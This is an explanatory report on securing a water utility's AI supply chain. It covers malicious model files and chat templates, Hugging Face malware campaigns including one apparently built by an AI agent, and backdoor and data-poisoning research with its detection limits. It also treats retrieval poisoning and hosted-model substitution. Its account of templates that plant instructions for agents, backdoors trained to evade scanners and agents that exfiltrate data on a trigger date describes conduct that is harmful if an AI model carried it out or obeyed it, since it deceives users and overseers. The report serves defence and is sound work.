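The utility's server now loads only files that the supplier signed, but the supplier could have unknowingly signed a harmful one. The file might contain a program that attacks the server, or the weights might contain a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning for malicious programs, but a backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code for a scanner to find.

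### How a model file can run a program

Python programmers have long saved models with pickle, a general tool for storing whatever a program has in memory. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the stored object, and a computer that loads the file carries them out. The instructions can call other functions, including ones that read passwords or open a network connection. Loading a model's weights should not require running any other code, because weights are only numbers.

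Safer formats, such as safetensors and the compressed format GGUF, store weights purely as data. A safetensors file contains a list of arrays and the numbers that fill them, and the loading software rejects the file if the two do not match exactly.

Most language models come with a chat template, a small program that combines the user's message and any standing instructions into the text the model reads.

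| Part of the package | How it can do harm | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Runs instructions while loading | Safetensors, or a loader that accepts only weights (the default since version 2.6 of PyTorch, a common AI library) |
| Custom model code | Runs if the customer allows the package to use its own code | Refusing permission, or reading the code first |
| Chat template | Adds text that the user never sees, or runs code on a server that doesn't restrict templates | Comparing it with the developer's original, and using software that restricts templates |
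| Unused space in a GGUF file | Holds a program that someone can start later | Checking that the file ends where the weights end |

In the pump case, the on-site language model arrives in safetensors format, but the fault-prediction model is a pickle file (an invented detail). The utility asks the supplier to convert it to safetensors. The supplier signs the new file and shows that both versions give the same scores on a month of past readings.

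### Malicious models on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026 the security site Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files, and five were malicious. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by the next day. The number of people affected may be lower, since one person can download a model several times.

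In the larger of two campaigns, the attacker added a remote-control program after the weights in two GGUF files. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts that the file's header lists, so it ignored the program and the models worked normally. The attacker later changed the chat templates so that the models would begin their replies with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. In the other campaign, a certain phrase in the user's message caused the template to add false instructions, aimed at AI agents that can run commands on their users' computers.

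Nothing harmful ran when the weights-only file loaded, as the format's designers intended, but the format did not protect users, because the attackers relied on a person or an agent to run the program afterwards. Safetensors would have blocked the hidden program but not the altered templates, which sit in a separate file. A customer who had pinned an earlier version would have had the program on disk without the instructions that made it dangerous.

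The scan found five malicious models among 226,310, or about one in 45,000. This is a minimum, because the scan checked for hidden data and suspicious templates and could not have detected a backdoor in the weights.

Two days before the scan, an AI agent published malicious models on the same platform. The security company JFrog describes the case in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises. A new account offered what looked like a small language model, but its files contained a program that steals passwords and keys. JFrog is highly confident that ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computers, built, uploaded and tested the program. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test ran the program on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. Nobody has identified the person directing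 the agent. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no other victims.

The agent's second attempt, five hours later, would have been harder to catch. This model contained only custom code, without weights or pickle files, so a pickle scanner would have had nothing to examine. Hugging Face displayed no warning. The program also sent stolen data to Hugging Face itself, so a firewall that allowed traffic to the platform would not have blocked it. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

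### What scanners and isolated loading add

A scanner checks files, without running them, for known malware and for instructions that a model does not need. Scanning takes few enough resources to apply to every file, but attackers can adapt to it. Düzgün warns that antivirus programs do not recognise the compressed version of the hidden program.

As with supplier security ratings, most alarms will be false because real cases are rare. Suppose a scanner catches all five malicious repositories and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would raise about 226 false alarms (226,310 × 0.001), so 5 of its 231 alarms, or about 2%, would be real. A flagged repository would still be roughly 1,000 times as likely to be malicious as an average one.

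Hugging Face would need staff to work through those 231 alarms. The utility has far fewer files. If it scans 20 new model files a year, it can expect a false alarm about once in 50 years, so it has time to investigate every alarm and should do so before accusing the supplier.

Next, a technician loads the model in isolation, on a test machine with no network connection or real passwords, and records which files the software reads and which addresses it tries to contact. This would have exposed the first of the agent's models, which began collecting keys as soon as it loaded, but not the program hidden in the GGUF files, which did nothing until someone ran the command.

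Isolation also limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. In June 2026, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that let malicious models run code. The utility therefore erases the test machine after each model, even if the scan and the test found nothing.

### Searching the weights for a backdoor

A backdoor is harder to find because the examiner usually knows neither what triggers it nor what it does. Three studies from 2026 show how much detection methods have improved.

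*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes a scanner for finding backdoors in language models. Language models memorise some of their training data, and in models with backdoors the poisoned examples were especially easy to extract. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It then looks for strings that recur in the output and places each one before some ordinary questions. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the question and make its answers less varied. The scanner flags the model if any of the ten most suspicious strings changes the answers enough.

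*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method of looking for backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then ranks every token (a word or piece of a word) by how strongly the changes respond to it. Because all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, the examiner also needs a few harmless fine-tuned versions of the same original model for comparison.

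In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors to compare search methods. The best method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the harmful behaviour.

| Study | Number of weights | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion | 36 of 41 with a fixed response; 5 of 6 that produce insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
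| Khilar | About 360 million | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Hughes and colleagues | 1 billion to 70 billion | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack | In one model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger |

These results cover only 13 clean models, which is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

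Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, so their result shows that the method can recognise a trigger once someone tries it. An examiner with a real suspect model would not know whether the trigger was on the list. Three methods that had to construct the trigger from scratch never found it. They kept producing strings that break down safety training in general, even in models without a backdoor.

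Most of these tests used short, fixed triggers, but an attacker could instead use a topic or a kind of task as the trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a released trigger scanner on 18 models with backdoors triggered by a task. The backdoored models' median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for clean models, so the scanner could not tell them apart. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether sampling a model's outputs would reveal a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 outputs was related to it.

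The examiner also needs some idea of what harm to look for. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that an ordinary model answers in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", which technically resembles a backdoor. An examiner who flagged every such effect would raise many false alarms. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs no knowledge of the behaviour, but to detect insecure code they used a separate program that finds security flaws, so someone had to think of that harm in advance. The utility would need a similar test for advice that omits a safety step.

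An attacker who knows the method can also train the model to evade it. Khilar did this by penalising the model during training for the pattern the method detects. The method then found none of the triggers in eight models, and every backdoor still worked perfectly.

Methods that read weights also become less reliable as models grow. Khilar cites a detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did only somewhat better than guessing at 7 billion. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, found the same trend in a multi-year US intelligence research programme. As models grew, searching for triggers worked better than reading weights but took much more computing. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem. They also found that nobody can yet remove a known backdoor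 and be sure none of it remains.

The utility has an outside reviewer run a scanner like Bullwinkel and colleagues' on the on-site language model, and the scanner flags nothing. If the chance of a backdoor with a fixed trigger and response was 1 in 1,000 before the scan (an invented figure), it is now about 1 in 8,000, because the scanner missed 5 of 41 such backdoors in the study. The chance of a backdoor triggered by a topic hardly changes.

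Comparing this model's weights with those of Developer A's original, which is available, could reveal only a backdoor that the supplier's fine-tuning had added. A backdoor already in Developer A's model would be in both sets of weights and would cancel out in the subtraction.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners will not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will reveal. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

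They give two kinds of construction, which rest on different assumptions. The first works for any model that sorts inputs into categories, and assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature. The trainer adds a hidden check that looks for a valid signature in the fine details of the input. Without the signing key, finding an input that activates the backdoor would be as hard as forging a signature, so years of testing would not help. This proof covers only examiners who can send inputs to the model but cannot read its weights, such as customers of hosted models.

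The second kind stays hidden even from an examiner who has the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and method but tampers with the random numbers that training starts from. The proof applies to two simple types of network. It assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, some of which modern cryptography also depends on.

Neither proof shows that someone could hide a backdoor this well in the weights of a large language model. However, Khilar cites later proofs that cover larger image-recognition models and, for one class of deep networks, show that a backdoor could be hidden even from an examiner with unlimited computing power.

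All these proofs assume that the attacker controls how the weights are produced. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data has less power. If training on those examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. If the trigger follows a rule too complex to learn from examples, the model cannot learn it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this.

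The defender still has to get the examples, and perhaps nobody has any before an attack. Kaneko's result is therefore most useful after a backdoor has been discovered, when investigators have recorded some of the inputs that activated it and need to block the rest.

For the pump product, a stranger who planted false repair reports would be a weaker attacker than a dishonest engineer who ran the supplier's training. The utility cannot count on any scan to catch the engineer's work. The rule that two people must approve each release offers some protection, but only if the second person can see how the first one trained the model.

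### What a clean test result proves

Acceptance tests measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. Suppose the on-site language model is tested on 3,000 randomly chosen requests from technicians and gives acceptable advice every time. If it failed 0.1% of the time, the chance of 3,000 good answers in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The utility can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For any test without failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

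Now suppose the model also has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one prompt per million. The chance of seeing the trigger at least once in 3,000 trials is 1 − 0.999999^3000, or about 0.3%. The utility would need about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An attacker can send the trigger deliberately, on the day it will do the most damage.

The 0.1% limit also holds only if the trials resemble real use and include enough of the cases that matter. Testing the fault-prediction model on 3,000 readings from healthy pumps would not show how often it misses faults. Even if the model caught all 50 past faults in the acceptance test, it could still be missing almost 6% of faults.

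Graders can also miss a failure that occurs during a test. *SilentCall* (2026) describes AI agents trained to send data to an attacker whenever the system date was in 2026. Their visible answers were the same with or without the trigger, so they would have passed a test that graded only answers. The utility's testers therefore also record every file the software opens and every connection it attempts.

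Random trials leave out the inputs an attacker would be most likely to choose, so the testers add some deliberately. They set the test server's clock to dates after installation, use the utility's own name and station names, and ask about unusual jobs such as work on chlorine pumps. These tests take little effort and might catch a careless attacker, but they cannot rule out a trigger the testers did not think of.

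The utility can test the fault-prediction model much more thoroughly if the model is simple enough to run on every possible input. Suppose it scores a pump using only the latest vibration, temperature, current and flow readings, and the utility's own software first rounds each reading to one of 100 levels. The model can then receive only 100^4, or 100 million, inputs. At 10,000 scores a second, a computer can try them all in under three hours and list every case where strong vibration gets a low risk score. Rounding also removes the fine details in the readings that Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors rely on.

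If the model instead used the last 24 hourly readings from each sensor, there would be 100^96 possible inputs, far too many to try. The utility asks the supplier to compare the two designs on 50 past faults. The simpler one catches 46 and the other catches 47 (all the figures for this test are invented). One extra fault in 50 could easily be chance, so the utility chooses the model it can test completely.

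It also sets an ordinary alarm to sound whenever a pump's vibration passes a fixed limit, whatever score the model gives.

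## Verifying where training and reference data came from

A scan of a finished model can miss a backdoor, so the utility also examines the data its models were trained on and the data they use while running. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends checking the suppliers of every kind of data in an AI system, not only the training data. The pump product depends on four kinds of data, and the utility can examine only some of them itself.

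| Data | Example in the pump product | Who can check it | What they can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's training data | Text behind the two language models | The developer, or a reviewer it admits | Sources, filtering, recorded hashes |
| Supplier's training and fine-tuning data | Other utilities' sensor readings, the supplier's repair reports | The supplier, or an auditor under the contract | Every record and each change to it |
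| Reference documents | Pump manuals, repair history | The utility | Who added each document, and whether it matches the original |
| Operator's own records | Vibration, temperature, current and flow | The utility | Whether the readings match the pump |

### Fixed datasets and lists of links

The supplier can hash a finished dataset when collection ends and compare the hash again before each training run.

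When a dataset is published as a list of links, an attacker can change the material behind the links after the list is released, which is called split-view poisoning. Hashing the list does not detect this, because the list itself stays the same. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied ten such datasets and found that some of the linked domains had expired and were for sale. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. Carlini and colleagues asked the maintainers to publish a hash of each image beside its link, and six of the ten datasets now include them.

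Checking these hashes also rejects a lot of harmless material. Carlini and colleagues compared a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018 with what the same links returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing an image changes its hash, so a strict check would have discarded most of the images that remained. A looser comparison would tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an image to pass it.

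A matching hash shows only that data is unchanged since publication, not that it was sound when published. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker could insert a false statement just before a snapshot, and the snapshot would keep it even if an editor removed it from the website an hour later. Anyone who downloaded the snapshot would get the false statement, and the hash would still match. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents this way, though their estimate ignored defences such as limits on how fast one account can edit.

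Data crawled from the open web is especially hard to verify, because pages change constantly and there is no agreed original to compare a copy against. A developer can freeze and hash its own copy so it can later establish what it trained on. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partners, suggests also checking whether sources agree. For example, a developer might use an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to alter many of them.

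### Recording each change to the data

Data usually goes through several changes before anyone trains on it. The NSA guidance recommends that someone sign the original, that whoever makes a change sign the new version, and that the records go into a log that people can add to but not edit. For the fault-prediction model, the log might look like this (the details are invented and the hashes shortened):

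| Step | Hash before | Hash after | Signed by | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a utility's readings | None | 3c1f | Supplier | Ask that utility for its own hash |
| Convert units | 3c1f | a902 | Supplier | Repeat the step and compare hashes |
| Remove station names | a902 | 77de | Supplier | Repeat the step and compare hashes |
| Label the faults | 77de | e05b | Contractor | Have someone else label a sample |

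Labelling depends on human judgement, so repeating it will not produce an identical file. The auditor checks how often the two people disagree and whether the disagreements favour one answer, such as "healthy". The contractor's accounts stayed open for eight months after labelling ended, so the auditor also searches the log for labels that changed during that time.

Few suppliers are likely to have such a complete log. NCSC-NZ says methods for tracking every change to a dataset are still being developed. Radanliev and colleagues automated similar records for a program that predicts cancer outcomes, but only in a simulated research environment. If the pump supplier kept no log when it first collected the data, it cannot reliably reconstruct one now, and the utility records the gap as a known unknown.

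### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Researchers used to measure poisoning mainly as a share of the training data, which implied that attacks would get harder as datasets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the phrase.

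Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

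Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the experiment did not show that 250 documents could teach a model to give subtly dangerous repair advice. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

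Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated adding comments to web pages and ran the pages through a public set of text-extraction and filtering tools to see how much planted text would survive. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting.

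Graf and colleagues then trained models to favour one company over a rival. The highest dose of poisoning shifted the preferences of their largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights, by 19 percentage points, but less than 3 points remained after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. The smallest model kept more of the effect, which suggested that larger models might be safer.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite. They poisoned the early training of models with up to 4 billion weights so that, as agents, the models would run a harmful command when they saw a trigger. The backdoor survived later training on clean data and worked more often in larger models. Tests of general ability did not reveal it. The results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning can dilute a general preference, but clean examples never contradict a rule that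 applies only when a trigger is present.

The number of documents still mattered. With one kind of trigger, poisoning 0.1% of the data made Hu and colleagues' largest model run the command on 20% of prompts, counting a success if any of 32 attempts worked. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate fell to 1.4%. That is a much weaker result than Souly and colleagues got with 250 documents, so 250 is not a general threshold. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) also reports that one backdoor partly survived clean fine-tuning, which cut its success rate from 100% to 40%.

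Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that models predicted clean text less well as the share of poisoned training data rose. A few hundred bad documents would probably be too small a share to make Developer A's model noticeably worse in ordinary use, so the utility cannot treat good general performance as evidence of clean data.

### The supplier's own training data

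The supplier fine-tuned the on-site language model on 20,000 repair reports (an invented figure), few enough to search in full. The auditor first has a program find every report that mentions opening a pump but not isolating the power. An engineer then reads 200 reports chosen at random. If 2% of the reports contained a dangerous error, the sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If an attacker had planted 20 reports, the sample would have only an 18% chance of including any of them, and the engineer would still have to recognise the report as false.

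Testing each batch of data separately can also miss an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model trained on them alone never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists from a model without that instruction to the training data, the second model answered in German 72% of the time when a request mentioned Michael, and never in the control requests. Their explanation is that the clean lists let the model connect German with the name instead of with the task of listing numbers.

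Adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples, as the NSA guidance advises, may not protect a model. More clean data barely weakened the fine-tuning attacks that Souly and colleagues tested, and it created the backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. The supplier should therefore run its tests on a model trained on the complete mixture, and repeat them whenever it adds a batch, even if the new data is clean.

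The fault-prediction model is small enough that the supplier can also follow NCSC-NZ's recommendation to train several versions on different parts of the data and compare them. Suppose the readings came from eleven utilities, and the supplier trains eleven versions, leaving out a different utility each time. Ten versions catch 45 or 46 of the 50 past faults, but the version trained without one particular utility's data catches 49 (all figures are invented). The extra faults are all worn bearings, and the supplier finds that this utility's staff had recorded worn bearings as healthy until they replaced them. Even without an attacker, these labels would have trained the model to miss a fault. The supplier corrects the labels, retrains the model and repeats the earlier tests.

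### Documents the system looks up

Before the on-site language model answers a request, search software finds passages in the manuals and repair history that seem relevant and adds them to the request. An attacker who plants a passage in those documents can therefore change the model's advice without altering the model or its training data.

One planted document may be enough to affect a system's answers. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), a single planted document raised the share of answers containing the attacker's claim from 19% to 80% on one set of questions, and five raised it to 100%. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about building rules. In all 225 poisoned test records, the system cited a single planted passage alongside the correct evidence. A technician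 therefore cannot assume that advice came from the right manual just because the system cites it.

Planted text is only slightly less effective in a larger collection. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), increasing the collection from 100,000 passages to 21 million reduced the attack's success at the search stage from 86% to 74%. Automatic detectors are not yet dependable. One described in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) caught 88% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 13%, but that rate rose to 58% when the system retrieved ten documents instead of five.

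The utility has a simpler option because it controls a small collection of manuals. It obtains each one directly from the pump's manufacturer, records the file's hash, and requires a second person to approve any addition or replacement. The product must show technicians the passage that supports each safety instruction, with its page number.

The repair history needs different treatment because crews add to it every day. Each entry includes the name of the technician who wrote it. The utility also keeps draft work orders out of the history until a technician confirms what was done. Otherwise, the on-site model could use the hosted model's mistakes as evidence in later answers.

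### The utility's sensor readings

Because sensor readings arrive continuously, the utility groups them into daily batches. Each batch holds 14,400 readings (150 pumps × 4 sensors × 24 hourly readings). A program hashes the batch together with the previous day's hash and copies the result to a separate system. If someone later edits a reading from March, the recomputed hashes will no longer match the stored copies from that day onwards. This check cannot detect a reading that was already false when it arrived.

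In March 2026, NCSC-NZ and its partner agencies added advice to quarantine and test outside data before using it, by holding it on an isolated machine until it passes basic checks. Isolation also guards against datasets that carry malicious code, like the one that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. The utility also quarantines its own readings before anyone retrains a model on them, and checks them for missing values, duplicates, impossible numbers and sudden jumps. Quarantine would delay the hourly risk scores, so live readings get only the automatic checks.

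Suppose a technician replaces a vibration sensor with one that reports in inches per second instead of millimetres per second. A worrying reading of 7.6 becomes 0.3, and the model scores a failing pump as healthy. The check for sudden jumps catches this, but it doesn't show whether an attack caused it. The NSA guidance treats abrupt change as a likelier sign of an attack than gradual change. That is a reasonable first guess, but the abrupt change here was innocent, and an attacker could lower the readings gradually, by 1% a week. After a year they would be about 41% too low, without a jump large enough to raise an alarm.

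Finding a slow change requires a measurement that the attacker cannot reach. Each month, a technician measures 20 randomly chosen pumps with a calibrated handheld meter that never connects to the sensor database. If 15 of the 150 vibration sensors are wrong, the technician has about a 90% chance of checking at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance is 13%, so the technician also measures every pump at stations without a spare.

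### When the developer keeps its sources secret

The utility cannot do any of this for the text behind the language models. The NSA guidance suggests asking a developer for assurances about its sources, certification that the data contains nothing known to be compromised, and evidence that its filters work. It also advises organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data not to use it for now. Applied to finished models, that advice would rule out most large language models, so the utility asks Developers A and B for facts that they can give without naming a single website:

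- what kinds of source they used, and when collection ended
- whether they kept and hashed a frozen copy of the training data
- whether they check the hashes of linked material when they download it
- how many deliberately planted documents their filters caught in a test
- whether they will search the data if someone later reports a trigger phrase
- what they did to look for compromised data before certifying that they knew of none

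The question about planted documents matters because a supplier who says "we filter our data" may mean only that it filters for quality. In Graf and colleagues' tests, the filters removed poor text regardless of who had written it, and 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed, not far below the 7.2% for pages with ordinary comments.

Developer A replies that it kept a hashed copy of its training data and will search it on request, but has never tested its filters with planted documents. Developer B offers only a certificate stating that it knows of no compromised data. (Both replies are invented for illustration.) The utility accepts Developer A's offer and writes it into the supplier's contract. It files Developer B's certificate with the date and the signer's name, and keeps the source of the hosted model's training data on its list of known unknowns.

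## Checking which model a hosted service is running

The utility sends text to Developer B's computers and gets text back. It never receives the files of the hosted model that drafts its work orders, so it cannot hash them.

To check which model a service is running, a customer has to look for patterns across many answers. Hashing the answers would not help, because hosted models usually choose each word partly at random, and even without that randomness, answers vary with the hardware and software. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, turned off the randomness and compared commercial services with their own copies of two open-weight models. Across 100 requests, the answers never matched exactly.

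### What can change behind the same name

| Change | Possible effect on the work orders |
|---|---|
| A different model | New kinds of mistake that planners have not learned to look for |
| A compressed version of the same model | Slightly more errors, or no measurable difference |
| A new system instruction | Shorter drafts that leave out a part or a tool |
| An altered filter | Refusals to draft jobs that mention chlorine |
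| A different host, or new software on the same host | Occasional bad drafts, or data stored in another country |

Some of these changes happen by accident or without the company's approval. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered system instructions. Its maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. InfoQ (2025) traces the bugs in the Claude incident of August and September 2025 to infrastructure, request routing and software compilation. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day, but that policy could not prevent accidental bugs.

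### Version labels and fixed test sets

The simplest check is to record the model name and version that the service returns with each answer. A change in either is a useful warning, but a lack of change is only weak evidence that the service is the same, because the provider writes these labels and may not update them when it changes a filter or an instruction.

Asking a model to identify itself is even less effective. In Cai and colleagues' tests, models usually named only their family and developer, and they correctly answered questions about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. Telling other companies' models that they were Meta's Llama made their answers much less reliable.

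A customer can also give the service the same questions every month and score the answers. This check can miss compression, which barely lowered the scores of the larger models that Cai and colleagues tested. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test before compression and 77.8% after. A customer who cares only about accuracy may not mind missing a change that small.

Larger falls matter, but even these take many prompts to detect. In the utility's earlier trial of 100 past jobs, planners rejected 12 wrong drafts (an invented figure) and let three through, so 85 were right. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 85% and a new version's is 80%. The utility wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of prompts it needs for each version is:

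n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.85 − 0.80)²

n = 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 900

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the scores vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a small difference takes many samples.

| Fall in accuracy | Prompts needed for each version |
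|---|---|
| 85% to 80% | About 900 |
| 85% to 75% | About 250 |
| 85% to 65% | About 70 |

The prompts must be independent, so asking 100 questions nine times does not count as 900 prompts. The utility issues about 500 work orders a year, so collecting 900 would take almost two years. With 100 work orders for each version, it would have about a 15% chance of detecting a five-point fall.

The utility needs fewer jobs if it gives both versions the same ones, because it can then compare the two results for each job. If 9% of the jobs succeeded only with the old version and 4% only with the new one, about 400 jobs would be enough.

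### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Scoring an answer only as right or wrong discards most of the information in it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared the wording instead. They asked a service and a reference copy of the same model to continue 25 Wikipedia passages, about ten times each. A program measured how often two answers had the same text in the same position. If answers from the same source resemble one another more than they resemble answers from the other source, the two models may differ. To see how large a difference in resemblance chance alone could produce, the program repeatedly shuffled the answers between the two groups and measured the difference each time.

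Gao and colleagues first tried this on models they had compressed or watermarked themselves, with a median detection rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 services from nine companies, all running Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each test cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's by about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI's services all passed. Co-author Liang co-founded that company, which the paper discloses.

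Cai and colleagues got weaker results with the same method. For smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time.

The method also needs a reference that the customer trusts. For an open-weight model, this can be a copy on the customer's own computer. Nobody outside Developer B has the weights of the hosted model, so the utility can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. That would reveal a change since the first test, but not a substitution that happened before it.

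### Token probabilities

Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some services return the highest of these probabilities with the answer. The probabilities reveal much more about the model than the chosen token does.

Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and compares the average token probabilities from different days. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. None of the four companies they asked confirmed a change; two did not reply, and two said they could not share details. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so published weights do not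 guarantee that a host keeps serving the same version.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a hosted model without seeing its token probabilities. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned those probabilities. The method uses prompts that leave a model almost exactly tied between two next words. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. The researchers monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public change log, which showed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per service per year.

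### Resellers that misstate the model

Resellers offer access to well-known models, often at a discount or in countries where the developers do not offer it. A water utility is unlikely to knowingly buy from a reseller, but one of its suppliers might do so to cut costs.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models from each of three resellers, for a total of 24 services. Their main tool sends chosen questions to a service and matches the replies to the most similar model in a database. Eleven services matched a model other than the one advertised. When they tried the tool on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of those running the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one false alarm would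 be expected among the 24 services.

The tool is less convincing when it names the substitute. At two resellers, it identified the supposed GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion weights. But those services scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small would be unlikely to score that well, so the services may have been running something else.

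*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper test. Models differ in which answers they give most often when asked to pick a number or a colour at random. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question from the official service. Miao and colleagues tried every swap among 16 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models they studied most closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. Each test of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. These were controlled swaps, so the results do not show how well the test would work against a reseller trying to evade it.

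### Base models that nobody disclosed

None of these comparisons would have shown that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, because the service was running the model Cursor had advertised. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) described building its own model as a strategic necessity for Cursor, and mentioned Kimi K2.5 only in an update on 21 March. eWeek reports that Cursor confirmed the connection after users pressed for an explanation.

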